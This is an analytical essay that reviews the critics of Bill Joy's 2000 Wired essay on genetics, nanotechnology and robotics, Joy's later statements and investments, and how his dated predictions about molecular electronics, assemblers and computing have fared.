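Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as easy. Joy had gone from genetic engineering to a White Plague, from simulations to runaway nanomachines, and from a self-copying peptide to a species of robots. They pointed out that Kauffman, who wrote the note on peptides, was unsure whether the discovery was important or "a mere curiosity".

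They also used this criticism against Joy's fear of self-replication. Thomas Malthus had argued at the end of the eighteenth century that population would outrun food. If population doubles every 25 years and food production rises by its original amount in the same period, then after two centuries population is 256 times its starting level and food production only nine times. Over the next two centuries, world population actually grew about sixfold, farmers became far more productive, and people who moved to cities had smaller families.

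Brown and Duguid concluded that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums was spreading along the coasts of France and California, but only because the habitat suited it and had no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys what it lives on. Early artificial replicators would be fragile and need special conditions, which people could control.

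The point about fragile machines is good, and it matches what Merkle said about how hard it would be to design a replicator that could survive outside. The point about viruses is less reassuring. Brown and Duguid compared an overly efficient virus to an overly strong nuclear reaction, which uses up its fuel in a single explosion. Such an explosion can still destroy a city, and someone who releases a germ to kill people has no reason to care whether the germ then dies out.

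### Can society correct itself in time?

Most of the corrections Brown and Duguid described came after something had gone wrong, and people can learn that way only from failures they survive. People turned further against reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and farmers uprooted engineered crops after StarLink. Brown and Duguid's clearest example of acting in advance was the Year 2000 bug, but programmers knew what the fault was and exactly when it would occur.

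Whether society can learn in time therefore depends on how many small accidents come before a fatal one. Suppose that one accident in a hundred would kill everyone. The chance of surviving twenty accidents is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent,

and people could learn something from each of them. If one accident in five were fatal, the chance would be about 1 percent. Nobody knows the true proportion. For laboratory accidents, Brown and Duguid's optimism seems reasonable, since engineers would probably build many replicators that barely worked before they built one that could live outdoors. It is less reasonable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can practise in secret and choose the worst design available.

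Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions and did not claim that society would correct itself automatically. They recalled that Americans had responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century with antitrust laws, the Red Cross and dozens of other associations. They also thought laboratories policed one another, because scientists in a network always watch each other's work. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a counterexample, since its employees kept it secret for years.

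Joy could have replied that he was asking for new institutions too. Brown and Duguid presented his remedy mainly as scientists of good conscience refusing to do dangerous work, but he had also proposed international inspections. Relinquishment would itself be a way for society to redirect a technology. He wanted society to act before the first disaster, and the only reason Brown and Duguid gave against this was that exaggerated fears can also do harm. They had a real example in Malthus, whose forecast helped justify harsh treatment of the poor.

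In their first reply, they had used Malthus differently, saying that he, like H. G. Wells and now Joy, had issued a warning that helped to prevent what he predicted. But they later credited better farming and smaller families, which makes Malthus a poor example of a warning that worked. The general idea is sensible, but it makes Joy's prediction hard to test, because if no disaster comes, he may have been wrong or people may have listened.

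### Dertouzos on faster chips

Michael Dertouzos argued in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column in MIT Technology Review, that faster chips do not make smarter machines. "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter," he wrote. He saw no research under way that would supply the missing intelligence, and he thought people should wait until they had more than imagination to go on.

This objection applies to the weakest step in Joy's argument about robots, since his main evidence was the expected growth in computing power. In his exchange with Kurzweil, Dertouzos supported it with the example of his own laboratory's speech systems, which worked only within a restricted subject. Joy's only defence is that much more computing power might let researchers try methods that were too slow before. That is possible, but faster chips don't show that the software methods would work. As Kurzweil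 pointed out, the objection doesn't apply to engineered viruses, which need no intelligence to spread.

Dertouzos also objected that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. His colleagues built time-sharing computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Defense Department's network was meant to save money on computers. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to civil aviation. He argued that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to decide in advance which technologies to give up.

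These examples do show that people might lose more from a ban than they expect. But if people cannot foresee the effects of a technology, they cannot know that it is safe either. Dertouzos also wanted people to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which requires someone to recognize the danger in time. He thought feeling and faith should help with the decision, but did not explain how they would help people detect a dangerous virus that reasoning had not revealed.

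In the exchange with Kurzweil, he compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or cut off someone's head. He thought the proportion of good to evil uses would match the proportion of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time. Joy could have accepted this and still seen a danger, because some tools let each evil person do far more harm. If one person in a million is willing to kill strangers, a world of six billion has 6,000 such people whatever tools they own. Each might kill a few people with an axe before someone stops him, but millions with a contagious germ.

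### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, shared Dertouzos's doubts about machine intelligence and explained more fully why fast computers disappoint. His *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) criticized "cybernetic totalism", his name for a set of beliefs he saw in many of his friends and colleagues. These included the beliefs that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers would soon become masters of matter and life. Lanier treated Joy's essay as the frightened version of this last belief.

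Lanier accepted that a computer a million times faster might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, which is close to Joy's own forecast. But he saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in software, which became slower and more bloated as processors improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every way, but he had to leave the same job running overnight. At one doubling every 18 months, processors had become about 100 times faster over those ten years.

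Part of the reason is mathematical. A program that compares every file with every other file makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about 2 million for 2,000. If the computer's speed and the number of files both double, the job takes twice as long. Parts of a machine also improve at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections that carried their data, so the data piled up.

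Lanier thought the worst problem with software was that it is brittle and "breaks before it bends". A small error can stop a large program, and programmers must keep old code working alongside new code written for a different purpose. He doubted that computers would escape these problems by rewriting themselves, because in the systems he knew, the parts that change fast can't change very much. For example, germs quickly become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots, which would be left begging people to reboot them.

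Joy also had a low opinion of software engineering and could have said much of this himself. But from the same experience, Lanier concluded that bad software would keep the dangerous machines from arriving, while Joy thought they would arrive and work badly. Lanier has the stronger argument about intelligent robots, since a million times more computing power won't help if the software can't use it.

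Lanier extended the argument to biology, where Joy's position is stronger. He took the plague Joy feared to depend on cheap software that could predict what a change to DNA would do. He did not expect such software, because biotechnology companies were filling their computers with data and models that could not work together. He thought designing and thoroughly testing a particular change to a living thing would remain "immensely difficult". He concluded that the same irritating software faults that kept programmers employed were "the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

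Lanier's argument directly answers the prediction Joy made in his interview with Walker, that the barrier to entry would disappear as biology moved onto computers. But people who make medicines need much better software than people who make weapons. A drug must work in nearly everyone who takes it and harm almost none of them. An attacker can release something he barely understands, and he can try again if a design fails. Once a germ spreads, it copies itself and no longer depends on software. The protection Lanier describes applies to an attack that requires precision, such as a plague aimed at one race, but not to one in which the attacker doesn't mind whom he kills.

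In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil credited Lanier with real enthusiasm for technology and said it was not always clear that Joy's manifesto had another half. Lanier still feared that expensive biotechnology might let the richest people live almost forever and become something like a separate species. He also called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because it gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility for what they build. Joy would probably have agreed, since he wrote his essay to make technologists take that responsibility.

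### Smalley and Drexler on assemblers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. He had become interested in nanotechnology after reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and was a leading supporter of research in the field. But he did not believe assemblers were possible. In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he asked how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never".

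Smalley had two objections to a robot that picks up atoms and puts them where it wants.

- **Fat fingers.** The robot's fingers must themselves consist of atoms, so they can't be much smaller than the things they handle. During a chemical reaction, several neighbouring atoms move at once, and the robot would need a finger for each of them. There isn't enough room for all those fingers in a space about a nanometre across.
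- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms bond to one another. An atom that sticks to the finger well enough for the robot to carry it may not let go in the right place.

These objections predate Joy's essay. The Los Angeles Times interview *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997) already mentions both by name. But Joy's essay made the question more urgent. Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Baum explained that Smalley feared nanotechnology would lose its public support because of talk about its dangers, and cited Joy's essay as a notable example of such talk.

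Drexler first said that he had never proposed what Smalley attacked. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry, so they did not need "Smalley fingers" to control each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complicated things without them.

Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but replied that they work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things, he said, cannot produce silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler's machine used something like enzymes, it would be limited to materials like wood, flesh and bone. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

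Drexler answered that his nanofactories would need no enzymes or living cells. Their machinery would bring two molecules together at a chosen place and angle, a method he called mechanosynthesis. The stickiness of atoms would help, because each atom would stay bonded to its neighbours during the reaction and need no finger to hold it. Keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, the machinery could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

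Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and he thought that guiding them along it would take a large group of other atoms shaped around the reaction, more or less an enzyme. He expected that very few reactions would work with Drexler's method.

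Drexler was right that the original argument about fingers did not refute his technical design, but he had invited the misunderstanding by writing for the public about machines that build things atom by atom. He also had no working machine and relied on calculations and simulations for the chemistry. A replicator would need to be very reliable. At one mistake in every million steps, a replicator of a billion atoms would begin with about 1,000 errors. To have an even chance of a perfect copy, the machine could make no more than about one mistake in 1.4 billion steps. Drexler's designs included spare parts to tolerate some failures, which would relax this requirement.

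Smalley had good reasons to think an assembler would be extremely hard to build, but he did not prove it impossible. He claimed that Drexler "implicitly" agreed with him because Drexler had not provided a working strategy, although Drexler had just written two letters disagreeing with him. At the end, Smalley described reading 30 essays by schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The children's fear is a reason for adults to be careful about what they tell them, but it isn't evidence about whether the chemistry would work.

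If Smalley was right, Joy's gray goo is impossible, at least in the form of tough mechanical replicators that no living thing could resist. But a large part of Joy's warning would still stand, because Smalley accepted that molecular machines can copy themselves in water, as cells do, and a deadly germ doesn't need steel or silicon. Joy could have dropped assemblers and kept his argument about engineered viruses.

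Drexler took the dangers seriously, but his replies did not help Joy much either. He thought the dangers made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential, and compared a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to "unilateral disarmament".

### Gilder and Vigilante on state control

George Gilder, who had hosted the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, answered the essay in 2001 with "Stop Everything . . . It's Techno-Horror!", an article he wrote with Richard Vigilante for the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*. The title mocks Joy but gives no reason to think a laboratory couldn't make a deadly virus.

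Gilder and Vigilante's political argument is more serious. They saw the essay as an invitation to state control of science, and thought that markets and freedom were the real protection. Joy's proposals gave them grounds for concern. He wanted sweeping inspections but never listed the research he would forbid, so officials would have had to decide where to stop. Brown and Duguid, who did not admire *Wired*'s hostility to government, also warned that people who overestimate a threat may come to treat civil liberties as "an expendable luxury".

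The history of biological weapons also partly supports the case for freedom. Soviet officials would have found it much harder to lie about the deaths at Sverdlovsk in a country with a free press and independent scientists.

Markets are a weaker protection than freedom, because a company can lose only what it owns. A company worth a billion dollars that causes a trillion dollars of damage can pay for at most a thousandth of it, so its shareholders may favor a risk that would be terrible for everyone else. Joy's proposal for compulsory insurance tried to solve this problem with a market. Customers can also punish a company that sells bad corn, as they did Aventis, but this threat doesn't deter terrorists, who have no customers.

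Governments can limit dangerous work without controlling all science, as existing rules on plutonium and smallpox show. The danger that Gilder and Vigilante identified grows with the amount of knowledge a government tries to control. Their objection is therefore stronger against the broad relinquishment in Joy's essay, which does not list what would be given up, than against a short list of forbidden experiments.

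| Critic | Premise denied | Where the objection matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Duguid | Nobody can slow or redirect the technologies | Commercial genetics |
| Dertouzos | Faster chips lead to intelligent machines, and people can judge in advance what to give up | Robotics and the remedy |
| Lanier | Software will improve enough to use the faster hardware | Robotics and computer-aided biology |
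| Smalley | Someone can build a self-copying assembler | Nanotechnology |
| Gilder and Vigilante | Limiting knowledge is safer than leaving science and markets free | The remedy |

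## What Joy said and did after 2000

Joy never published a sequel to the essay. The evidence for his later views is a handful of interviews and talks, and one newspaper article he wrote with Kurzweil. He continued to believe in the danger for at least eleven years, but the remedy he proposed changed considerably and ended up close to what some of his critics had originally recommended.

### The campaign of 2000 and 2001

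Joy spent the rest of 2000 arguing his case. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, estimated that Joy produced at least one follow-up article or talk a week. On 11 October he was due to lecture on "Science and Safety in the Information Age" at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer had directed for almost twenty years after the war.

In his interview with Walker, Joy was as worried as before and explained why he expected attackers to beat defenders. A defence against nuclear weapons has to be perfect. In biology, no single action protects people against all viruses, so the defender has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen yet. Joy said this would take something like a perfect immune system, which he called impossible. He was right that it is impossible, but most people survive most infections without one.

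He also compared the new technologies with environmental damage, which builds up from the actions of many people who are each behaving reasonably, such as by burning fuel. He thought genetics and nanotechnology posed a "more dire" problem because one individual could directly do harm on the same scale. This contrast doesn't fit his greatest worry at the time, an ordinary business venture that goes disastrously wrong. The managers of that business would also be behaving reasonably, like the drivers and farmers who warm the climate.

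Joy was vaguer about what to do. When Walker asked whether he could see a political movement capable of constraining technological development as a whole, Joy replied that this would be "very rational". But he thought society lacked the institutions for it and would have to invent some. He reckoned that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, so people could not agree on rules in time. He gave no basis for the figure. In the end he asked for "extreme caution", a much milder request than giving up lines of research. In another interview that October, with Zac Goldsmith of *The Ecologist*, he apparently said that some of the dangers were worse than he had made them sound in the essay.

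Joy did not change his mind about Kurzweil's future. He told Walker that it was arrogant to think of designing a world after biology, and that if people made silicon life and let it evolve, "it won't be human for long". He did not object in the same way to people living much longer in the bodies they already have. The two men were still arguing in public on 7 December 2001, when they recorded the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), a programme about whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it.

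By then the attacks of 11 September had given Joy a new example. In *How much do we need to know?*, a *New Scientist* interview (Huang, 2006), he called them "a huge warning about asymmetric warfare", meaning war in which a few people can badly hurt a much stronger opponent. According to the interview, he was living in New York at the time, his company had a floor in one of the buildings that fell, and a friend was on one of the planes.

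The September 11 attacks supported one part of Joy's argument, because a small group had wanted to kill thousands of strangers and had succeeded. They didn't test the rest, because the hijackers used aeroplanes built by large companies and released nothing that could copy itself. Joy recognised this, and described the attacks as a collision between two technologies of the early twentieth century, the aeroplane and the skyscraper. He did not want the same thing to happen with the technologies of the twenty-first.

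### Leaving Sun, and two books in a drawer

Sun announced on 9 September 2003 that Joy was leaving and had no definite plans. He later told Bochannek that he had done everything he wanted there. He had also disagreed with Scott McNealy after the downturn of 2000, because Joy wanted a larger layoff and thought the company was running too many projects with too little money. And he had become interested in saving energy.

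None of these reasons comes from the essay. Joy had written there that he would be morally obliged to stop working on software if he came to believe that making it more reliable made the world more dangerous, but there is no sign that he had come to believe this. In the interview he gave Reiss that December, he was cheerful about how much good software could still be written for the machines people already owned, even though he now expected Moore's law to end around 2014.

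Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay, but pointed out that the title was *Wired*'s. It suits the passages about robots, which might run the world without people, but makes less sense for gray goo, which would leave nobody to have a future. He also wished that people reading the essay on the Web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting the Unabomber. He called this being "hoist by my own device", because he had spent much of his career helping to build the network they read it on.

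Joy said that very few of his critics' objections were "well-considered" and that people did not seem to want to spend much time on the subject. This was unfair, because Freitas had by then published his calculations on gray goo, and Brown and Duguid had answered Joy twice, at length. Joy made an exception for critics who wrote about what people should do, and found them the most interesting.

Joy had written two manuscripts for a book to follow the essay. The first was "a wake-up call", which he dropped because people no longer needed one after September 11. His biggest worry in 2000 had been that nobody was paying attention. The second set out remedies, but he was not satisfied with them and was holding off. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he told Reiss. He does not seem to have published either manuscript.

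Joy's reason for holding back the second book does him credit, but it was also a concession to the many readers who had accepted his description of the danger and complained that he gave them little to do about it. After more than three years of work, and apart from the short list of measures in *The Washington Post*, he still had no proposals he was willing to defend at book length. He still believed in the danger, but he had found, as his critics had, that designing a way to relinquish technologies is much harder than recommending it.

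In the interview, Joy was already proposing much less than he had in the essay, which called for inspections on an unprecedented scale. He said he was not asking the government to act, because centralized strategies did not work. His example was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for finding terrorists by searching enormous collections of personal data. He wanted scientists to police themselves, with an oath and some leadership from international organizations such as Pugwash.

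Reiss asked what would make scientists accept this, and Joy answered, "Catastrophe." He thought that after one serious accident, people would want to jail the researchers who put the gene sequences of germs on the internet. He may have been right about how people behave, but a plan that starts working only after a catastrophe doesn't serve the essay's purpose, which was to get people to act before a disaster they might not survive.

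Joy was more persuasive on civil liberties. Gilder and Vigilante had warned that limits on science would lead to state control. Joy feared that a lack of limits would lead there, because a government that expects any citizen to be able to start a plague will want to watch every citizen. He told Reiss that people might have to do without "some of the power of high technology" to stay free. Gilder and Vigilante have a point, since somebody has to enforce a limit, but if a dangerous technique stays inside a few hundred laboratories, officials can watch those laboratories instead of people's homes.

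### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 two teams of scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. It turned out to be a bird flu that had jumped directly to humans. The American health department put the full genome in GenBank, a public database, to help researchers understand how the virus had evolved.

On 9 October, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil called the decision to publish the genome "extremely dangerous" and wanted the data taken down at once. Eight days later, he and Joy published *A recipe for destruction* in *The New York Times* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). It repeated the argument of Joy's essay, this time about one document that anybody could download.

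Boing Boing (2005) reproduced the central passage, in which Kurzweil and Joy called the publication "extremely foolish". They described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and pointed out that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was worse than a bomb design, partly because a bomb builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium. They admitted making the virus from scratch would be difficult, though "far from impossible".

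The 1918 flu genome is a much better example of knowledge-enabled mass destruction than anything in the essay. The virus had existed and had killed tens of millions, so nobody could call it science fiction. But the comparison with a bomb design leaves out the genome's medical use. It could help scientists recognize which bird viruses were getting close to infecting people easily, at a time when bird flu was already causing alarm in Asia. Relatives of the 1918 virus had also circulated among people for decades, so many people in 2005 probably had some protection against it. These points don't prove that the department was right to publish, but calling publication "extremely foolish" gives too little weight to the benefits.

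Withdrawing the genome would also have been difficult in practice, because removing it from a public database after a few days would not have removed the copies. An influenza virus genome has about 13,500 letters, which fit on roughly five printed pages. In the passages quoted by the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil and Joy wanted scientific organizations to reach international agreements limiting future publications of this kind. They also wanted a wider discussion of what governments, scientists and industry should each do.

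They also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or artificial. This was a change of mind for Joy, whose essay had used the Manhattan Project as a warning and dismissed defences against engineered germs. Kurzweil had always wanted such defences and may have written those lines, but Joy put his name to them, and within months his firm was investing in the same kind of work.

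The two men had roughly converged on what to give up. Kurzweil, who had spent years warning against broad limits on research, now wanted to keep a finished piece of science out of public view. Joy had earlier wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, but here he objected to the publication of a particular genome, which is fine-grained relinquishment, though he did not call it that.

### The pandemic fund and the talk at TED

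In January 2005 Joy became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Early in 2006 the firm announced a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Joy told Huang that it was starting with bird flu. He wanted several new antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid tests, and vaccines that factories could make quickly.

This was a sensible list, and it addressed the strongest point in his case against vaccines, the years it took to develop one. But the fund was small. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $20 billion in 2005 dollars, so the fund was about one percent of the size of the project that Joy and Kurzweil had asked for. Private investors have little reason to go much further, because a vaccine against a germ that has not yet appeared has hardly any customers except governments.

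Joy said that a pandemic kills a thousand times as many people as a normal flu season, which is too high even for the 1918 pandemic. When Joy spoke, the World Health Organization usually estimated that flu killed 250,000 to 500,000 people in a normal year, so the 50 million deaths of 1918 were 100 to 200 times as many. Adjusting for population growth since 1918 raises the ratio only to several hundred. Joy's point that people had no feeling for the scale of the danger still holds.

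Joy still favored restricting information. He told Huang that scientists were still publishing the sequences of dangerous germs and that this was "really quite dangerous", particularly as the same tools that might cure many diseases would be available to people who wanted to cause them. But he now thought that people could greatly reduce the risk "without losing much of our ability to innovate", whereas in the essay he had expected to give up much more.

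Joy also took his idea of compulsory insurance further than before. Under his plan, companies could sell a drug based on an insurer's estimate of its risk instead of a regulator's judgement that it was safe, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. He described this as less regulation and more accountability. But for a new germ, insurers would have nothing like the record of millions of accidents that lets them price car insurance, and the individuals with "revenge on their minds" whom Joy feared most would not buy insurance.

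His strangest argument came at the end of the interview, when Huang asked what he would like to ask the god of technology. Joy wondered whether a perfect immune system would be a disadvantage, since a creature that never falls ill has no pressure to evolve. If the same is true of a society, it has to stay vulnerable, attackers will always have an advantage, and people should limit access to some information. In 2000 he had told Walker that a perfect defence was impossible, and now he suspected that it would be a bad idea even if possible. But natural selection works by killing the vulnerable over many generations, and a society can learn faster by studying an epidemic in another country or simulating one on a computer. Joy was also paying for vaccines, so he can't have thought that people should stay vulnerable on purpose.

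Huang interviewed Joy in Monterey at TED, a conference on technology, entertainment and design, where Joy also gave a talk. Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* reproduces the passage in which Joy returned to the essay. After describing how technology could help with education, the environment and pandemics, he asked whether that would solve the larger problem he had written about in *Wired*. He feared it would not, because "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology". A very small number of people could still abuse technology, he said, and the rest could not fight "at a million-to-one disadvantage".

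He may have got that ratio from September 11. He told Huang that the attack cost a million dollars, did a billion dollars' damage, and set off a trillion-dollar response that made things worse. The response cost a million times as much as the attack, but the damage was only a thousand times as much, and victims choose how to respond. With a more careful response, the disadvantage would still be large, but nearer a thousand to one.

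The claim that more technology can't help with managing technology is too sweeping. A company that makes DNA to order can use software to compare each order with a list of dangerous germs and refuse the ones that match. Merkle's scheme for keeping the blueprint out of the replicator was another technical way to control a technology. Joy could fairly say that somebody has to make companies use such methods, and that this takes policy. He proposed starting with markets, and hoped that a new administration in Washington might be more interested than the one then in office.

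### Did he recant?

Some people took the TED talk as a sign that Joy had changed sides. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) thought Joy had gone from looking like a technology pessimist in 2000 to being "something of a cautiously optimistic agnostic" after 2006. Danaylov, who ran a podcast about the future of technology, had been trying without success to interview Joy, so he was going by the talk.

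The best evidence for his reading is Joy's answer when Huang asked whether the human race would survive the next hundred years. Joy said he did not expect it to die out, though people "could make a pretty big mess". This sounds like a retreat from the line above the original essay, which said that the new technologies were "threatening to make humans an endangered species".

Joy's statement that he did not expect extinction this century was a smaller change than it sounds. He had never put his own number on the risk, and the estimate he quoted from Leslie comes to about 7 percent a century if spread evenly. Someone who believed that figure would not expect extinction this century either, but would still think the danger was far too high. In the same talk, Joy also said that technology couldn't put things right. His tone had certainly softened, though, and he talked much more about pandemics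 and terrorism than about the end of the species.

In an oral history recorded on 30 March 2011, Bochannek asked Joy whether his fears had come true. Joy said that people still had to learn to manage these technologies, and that the issues he had raised "still bear down on us". The nuclear accident at Fukushima was then less than three weeks old, and the reactors were not yet stable. Joy asked Bochannek to imagine having the same trouble with an engineered virus or something else that could replicate, and thought that dealing with it might be "almost beyond our imagination". He said that people ought to proceed with caution but did not seem to be doing so.

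Joy changed his mind about defences against disease, without ever saying so, and narrowed what he wanted scientists to give up, but he did not recant. He also seems to have lost interest in some of the dangers. The essay began with a conversation about robots, but when he explained in 2003, 2006 and 2011 what might go wrong, his examples were mostly germs, terrorists and accidents, and hardly ever gray goo or robots that take over the Earth. He never withdrew those fears, and he had told Reiss that he stood by the whole essay.

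By 2011, Joy considered a different danger, climate change, "almost" more pressing. Melting tundra releases methane and melting ice leaves a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight, so warming can cause further warming. He told Bochannek that he could work on this danger from "the solution side". He also said that he was not very good at policy and found it depressing. He had decided that the remaining problem was one of policy, so his dislike of policy work probably explains why he said so little in public about the essay after 2006.

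### Clean energy and the charge of hypocrisy

At Kleiner Perkins, Joy worked mainly on energy, a subject his friend Amory Lovins had got him interested in. John Doerr, a partner who had sat on Sun's board, had offered him the job. By 2011 the firm had invested in 50 or 60 companies working on sustainability. Joy told Bochannek that he and his colleagues looked at thousands of ideas a year to find a few good ones, among them better batteries and new ways to use the wind, the tides and the heat of the Earth. He wanted the results to be cheaper than coal so that they would "go viral". He hoped this would be the best work of his life.

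Joy was open to criticism for warning the world about technology and then making his living by investing in it. Reiss had put an early version of this criticism to him in 2003, suggesting that a cynic would see only one result of the essay, an Audi advertisement in which Joy appeared with "Jini" and "Java" painted on his face. Joy replied that nothing would happen on these issues while the Bush administration was in power, which may have been true but did not address the criticism.

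Joy's essay never asked people to stop investing in technology, so most of the complaint fails. He wanted to limit certain kinds of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which do not include batteries. He was also already an investor when he wrote the essay, having cofounded the venture firm HighBAR in 1999. His firm set aside $100 million for new materials, including carbon nanotubes, which he hoped to see in fuel cells and water filters. Companies call this nanotechnology, but carbon nanotubes lack the ability to copy themselves, which was the source of the danger Joy described.

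Other facts are harder to square with the essay's warnings. In his last years at Sun, Joy looked at new physical bases for computing, and the possibilities he mentioned to Bochannek included molecular computing, whose progress had alarmed him in 1999. Kleiner Perkins had one group that invested in the life sciences and another for computing. In 2011 Joy advised young people to consider the life sciences, and brain science if they wanted a really long career. Kurzweil had been counting on brain science to show engineers how to build a mind.

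Joy's investing is most open to criticism from his own essay, which warned that small, sensible advances could add up to a great danger. An investor can always say that any single company is harmless, and he will usually be right. Joy's best defence is that he wanted rules that would bind everybody, himself included, and a person can ask for a rule without first obeying it alone. If he had kept his money out of molecular computing, someone else would have invested. But people who worked on the dangerous technologies could say the same, and Joy had written the essay to persuade them that this defence was not good enough.

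### The Berkeley talk

Joy returned to Berkeley in 2025 to talk about half a century of computing. The talk drew 259 people, according to *50 Years of Advancements*, the event page of CSGE, a group of entrepreneurs who graduated from Berkeley in computer science. According to the page's summary, Joy had arrived in 1975 expecting to do theory, because he was tired of writing code and the department had no proper computer of its own, but then Unix and the internet came along.

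The biographical note on the page lists the *Wired* essay third, after Berkeley Unix and Sun, which suggests that Joy hasn't disowned it. The note also describes him as a former investor in clean technology, and as an investor in and unpaid adviser to a company called Nodra.AI. Of his known investments, Nodra.AI is the closest to what he feared in 2000, when he counted machine intelligence among the three great dangers. How close depends on what the company makes, since a program that does one narrow job is very different from a robot species.

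The advance summary lists managing technology, climate change and the future of "scientific and AI computing" as topics, but it does not give Joy's conclusions. EdTech Türkiye's *Bill Joy's Vision* reports that a recording is on the group's YouTube channel. No transcript has been found, and the summary is not enough to attribute an opinion to him, so his current view of AI remains an open question.

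## How the essay's predictions have fared

Joy made most of his forecasts in passing while arguing for his proposal, but he gave dates for several. The two about nanotechnology have failed. The one about computers has held up better than his reasoning for it. He gave no date for his warning about small groups.

| Prediction | Joy's words | Due | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics becomes a big business | "mature quickly and become enormously lucrative within this decade" | About 2010 | Failed |
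| Scientists make the breakthrough that leads to assemblers | "quite likely within the next 20 years" | 2020 | Failed |
| Computers become a million times faster | "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today" | 2030 | Not yet due for desktop machines; already true of the largest ones on sale |
| Engineers can build an intelligent robot | Advances in computing "seem to make it possible by 2030" | 2030 | Not yet due |
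| A few people can cause mass destruction | "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" | No date | Too vague to judge, and not borne out so far |

### Molecular electronics

Molecular Electronics Corp. wanted to make computer memory, and when Markoff wrote about it in March 2000, its executives believed they had already solved all the difficult research problems. About five years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup wants to make electronics out of single molecules* (2022), flash memory had taken over the memory market, silicon still dominated chips, and Tour had left molecular electronics. Price was part of the problem, as Tour told Semiconductor Digest that makers of ordinary memory "were selling memory for less than it costs to make it", which no newcomer could match.

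Molecular electronics did advance. In June 2000 Reed and Tour wrote that nobody had made a molecular transistor, and researchers reported one that year, built around a single ball-shaped carbon molecule. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) also describes a 160-kilobit molecular memory from 2007. It degraded and did not always switch cleanly, and an 8-gigabyte music player of that year held 400,000 times as much.

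Diodes, which let current flow mainly in one direction, have been a problem for even longer. In *Engineering Molecular Rectification*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) report that in most molecular diodes the forward current is less than 1,000 times the reverse current. A few experiments since 2017 have reached ratios of 100,000 or far more, but often only under idealized conditions. They write that after five decades of work, performance comparable to silicon's "has proved elusive". The published version of their review, *Molecular Rectification*, still lists how to build stable devices and fit them into complex circuits as open questions.

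Nanowerk is more optimistic, calling molecular electronics a "candidate technology" that could one day pack in 1,000 times as many devices as silicon. But since it is still only a candidate in 2026, it did not become enormously lucrative by 2010. One remaining obstacle is heat. Organic molecules break down above 200°C, while several standard chipmaking steps take place above 400°C, so manufacturers would have to add the molecules at the end. Another is putting each molecule in the right place. *Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures* (2025) describes a method that uses DNA as a scaffold, and presents it as the first indication that single-molecule devices can be made reliably in large numbers.

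Joy's mistake was common. *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials*, Mody's history of silicon's rivals, reports that Smalley, the chemist who scoffed at Drexler's assemblers, told *Business Week* in 1998 that only molecular electronics lay beyond the 100-nanometre barrier. Chipmakers passed that barrier about five years later using silicon.

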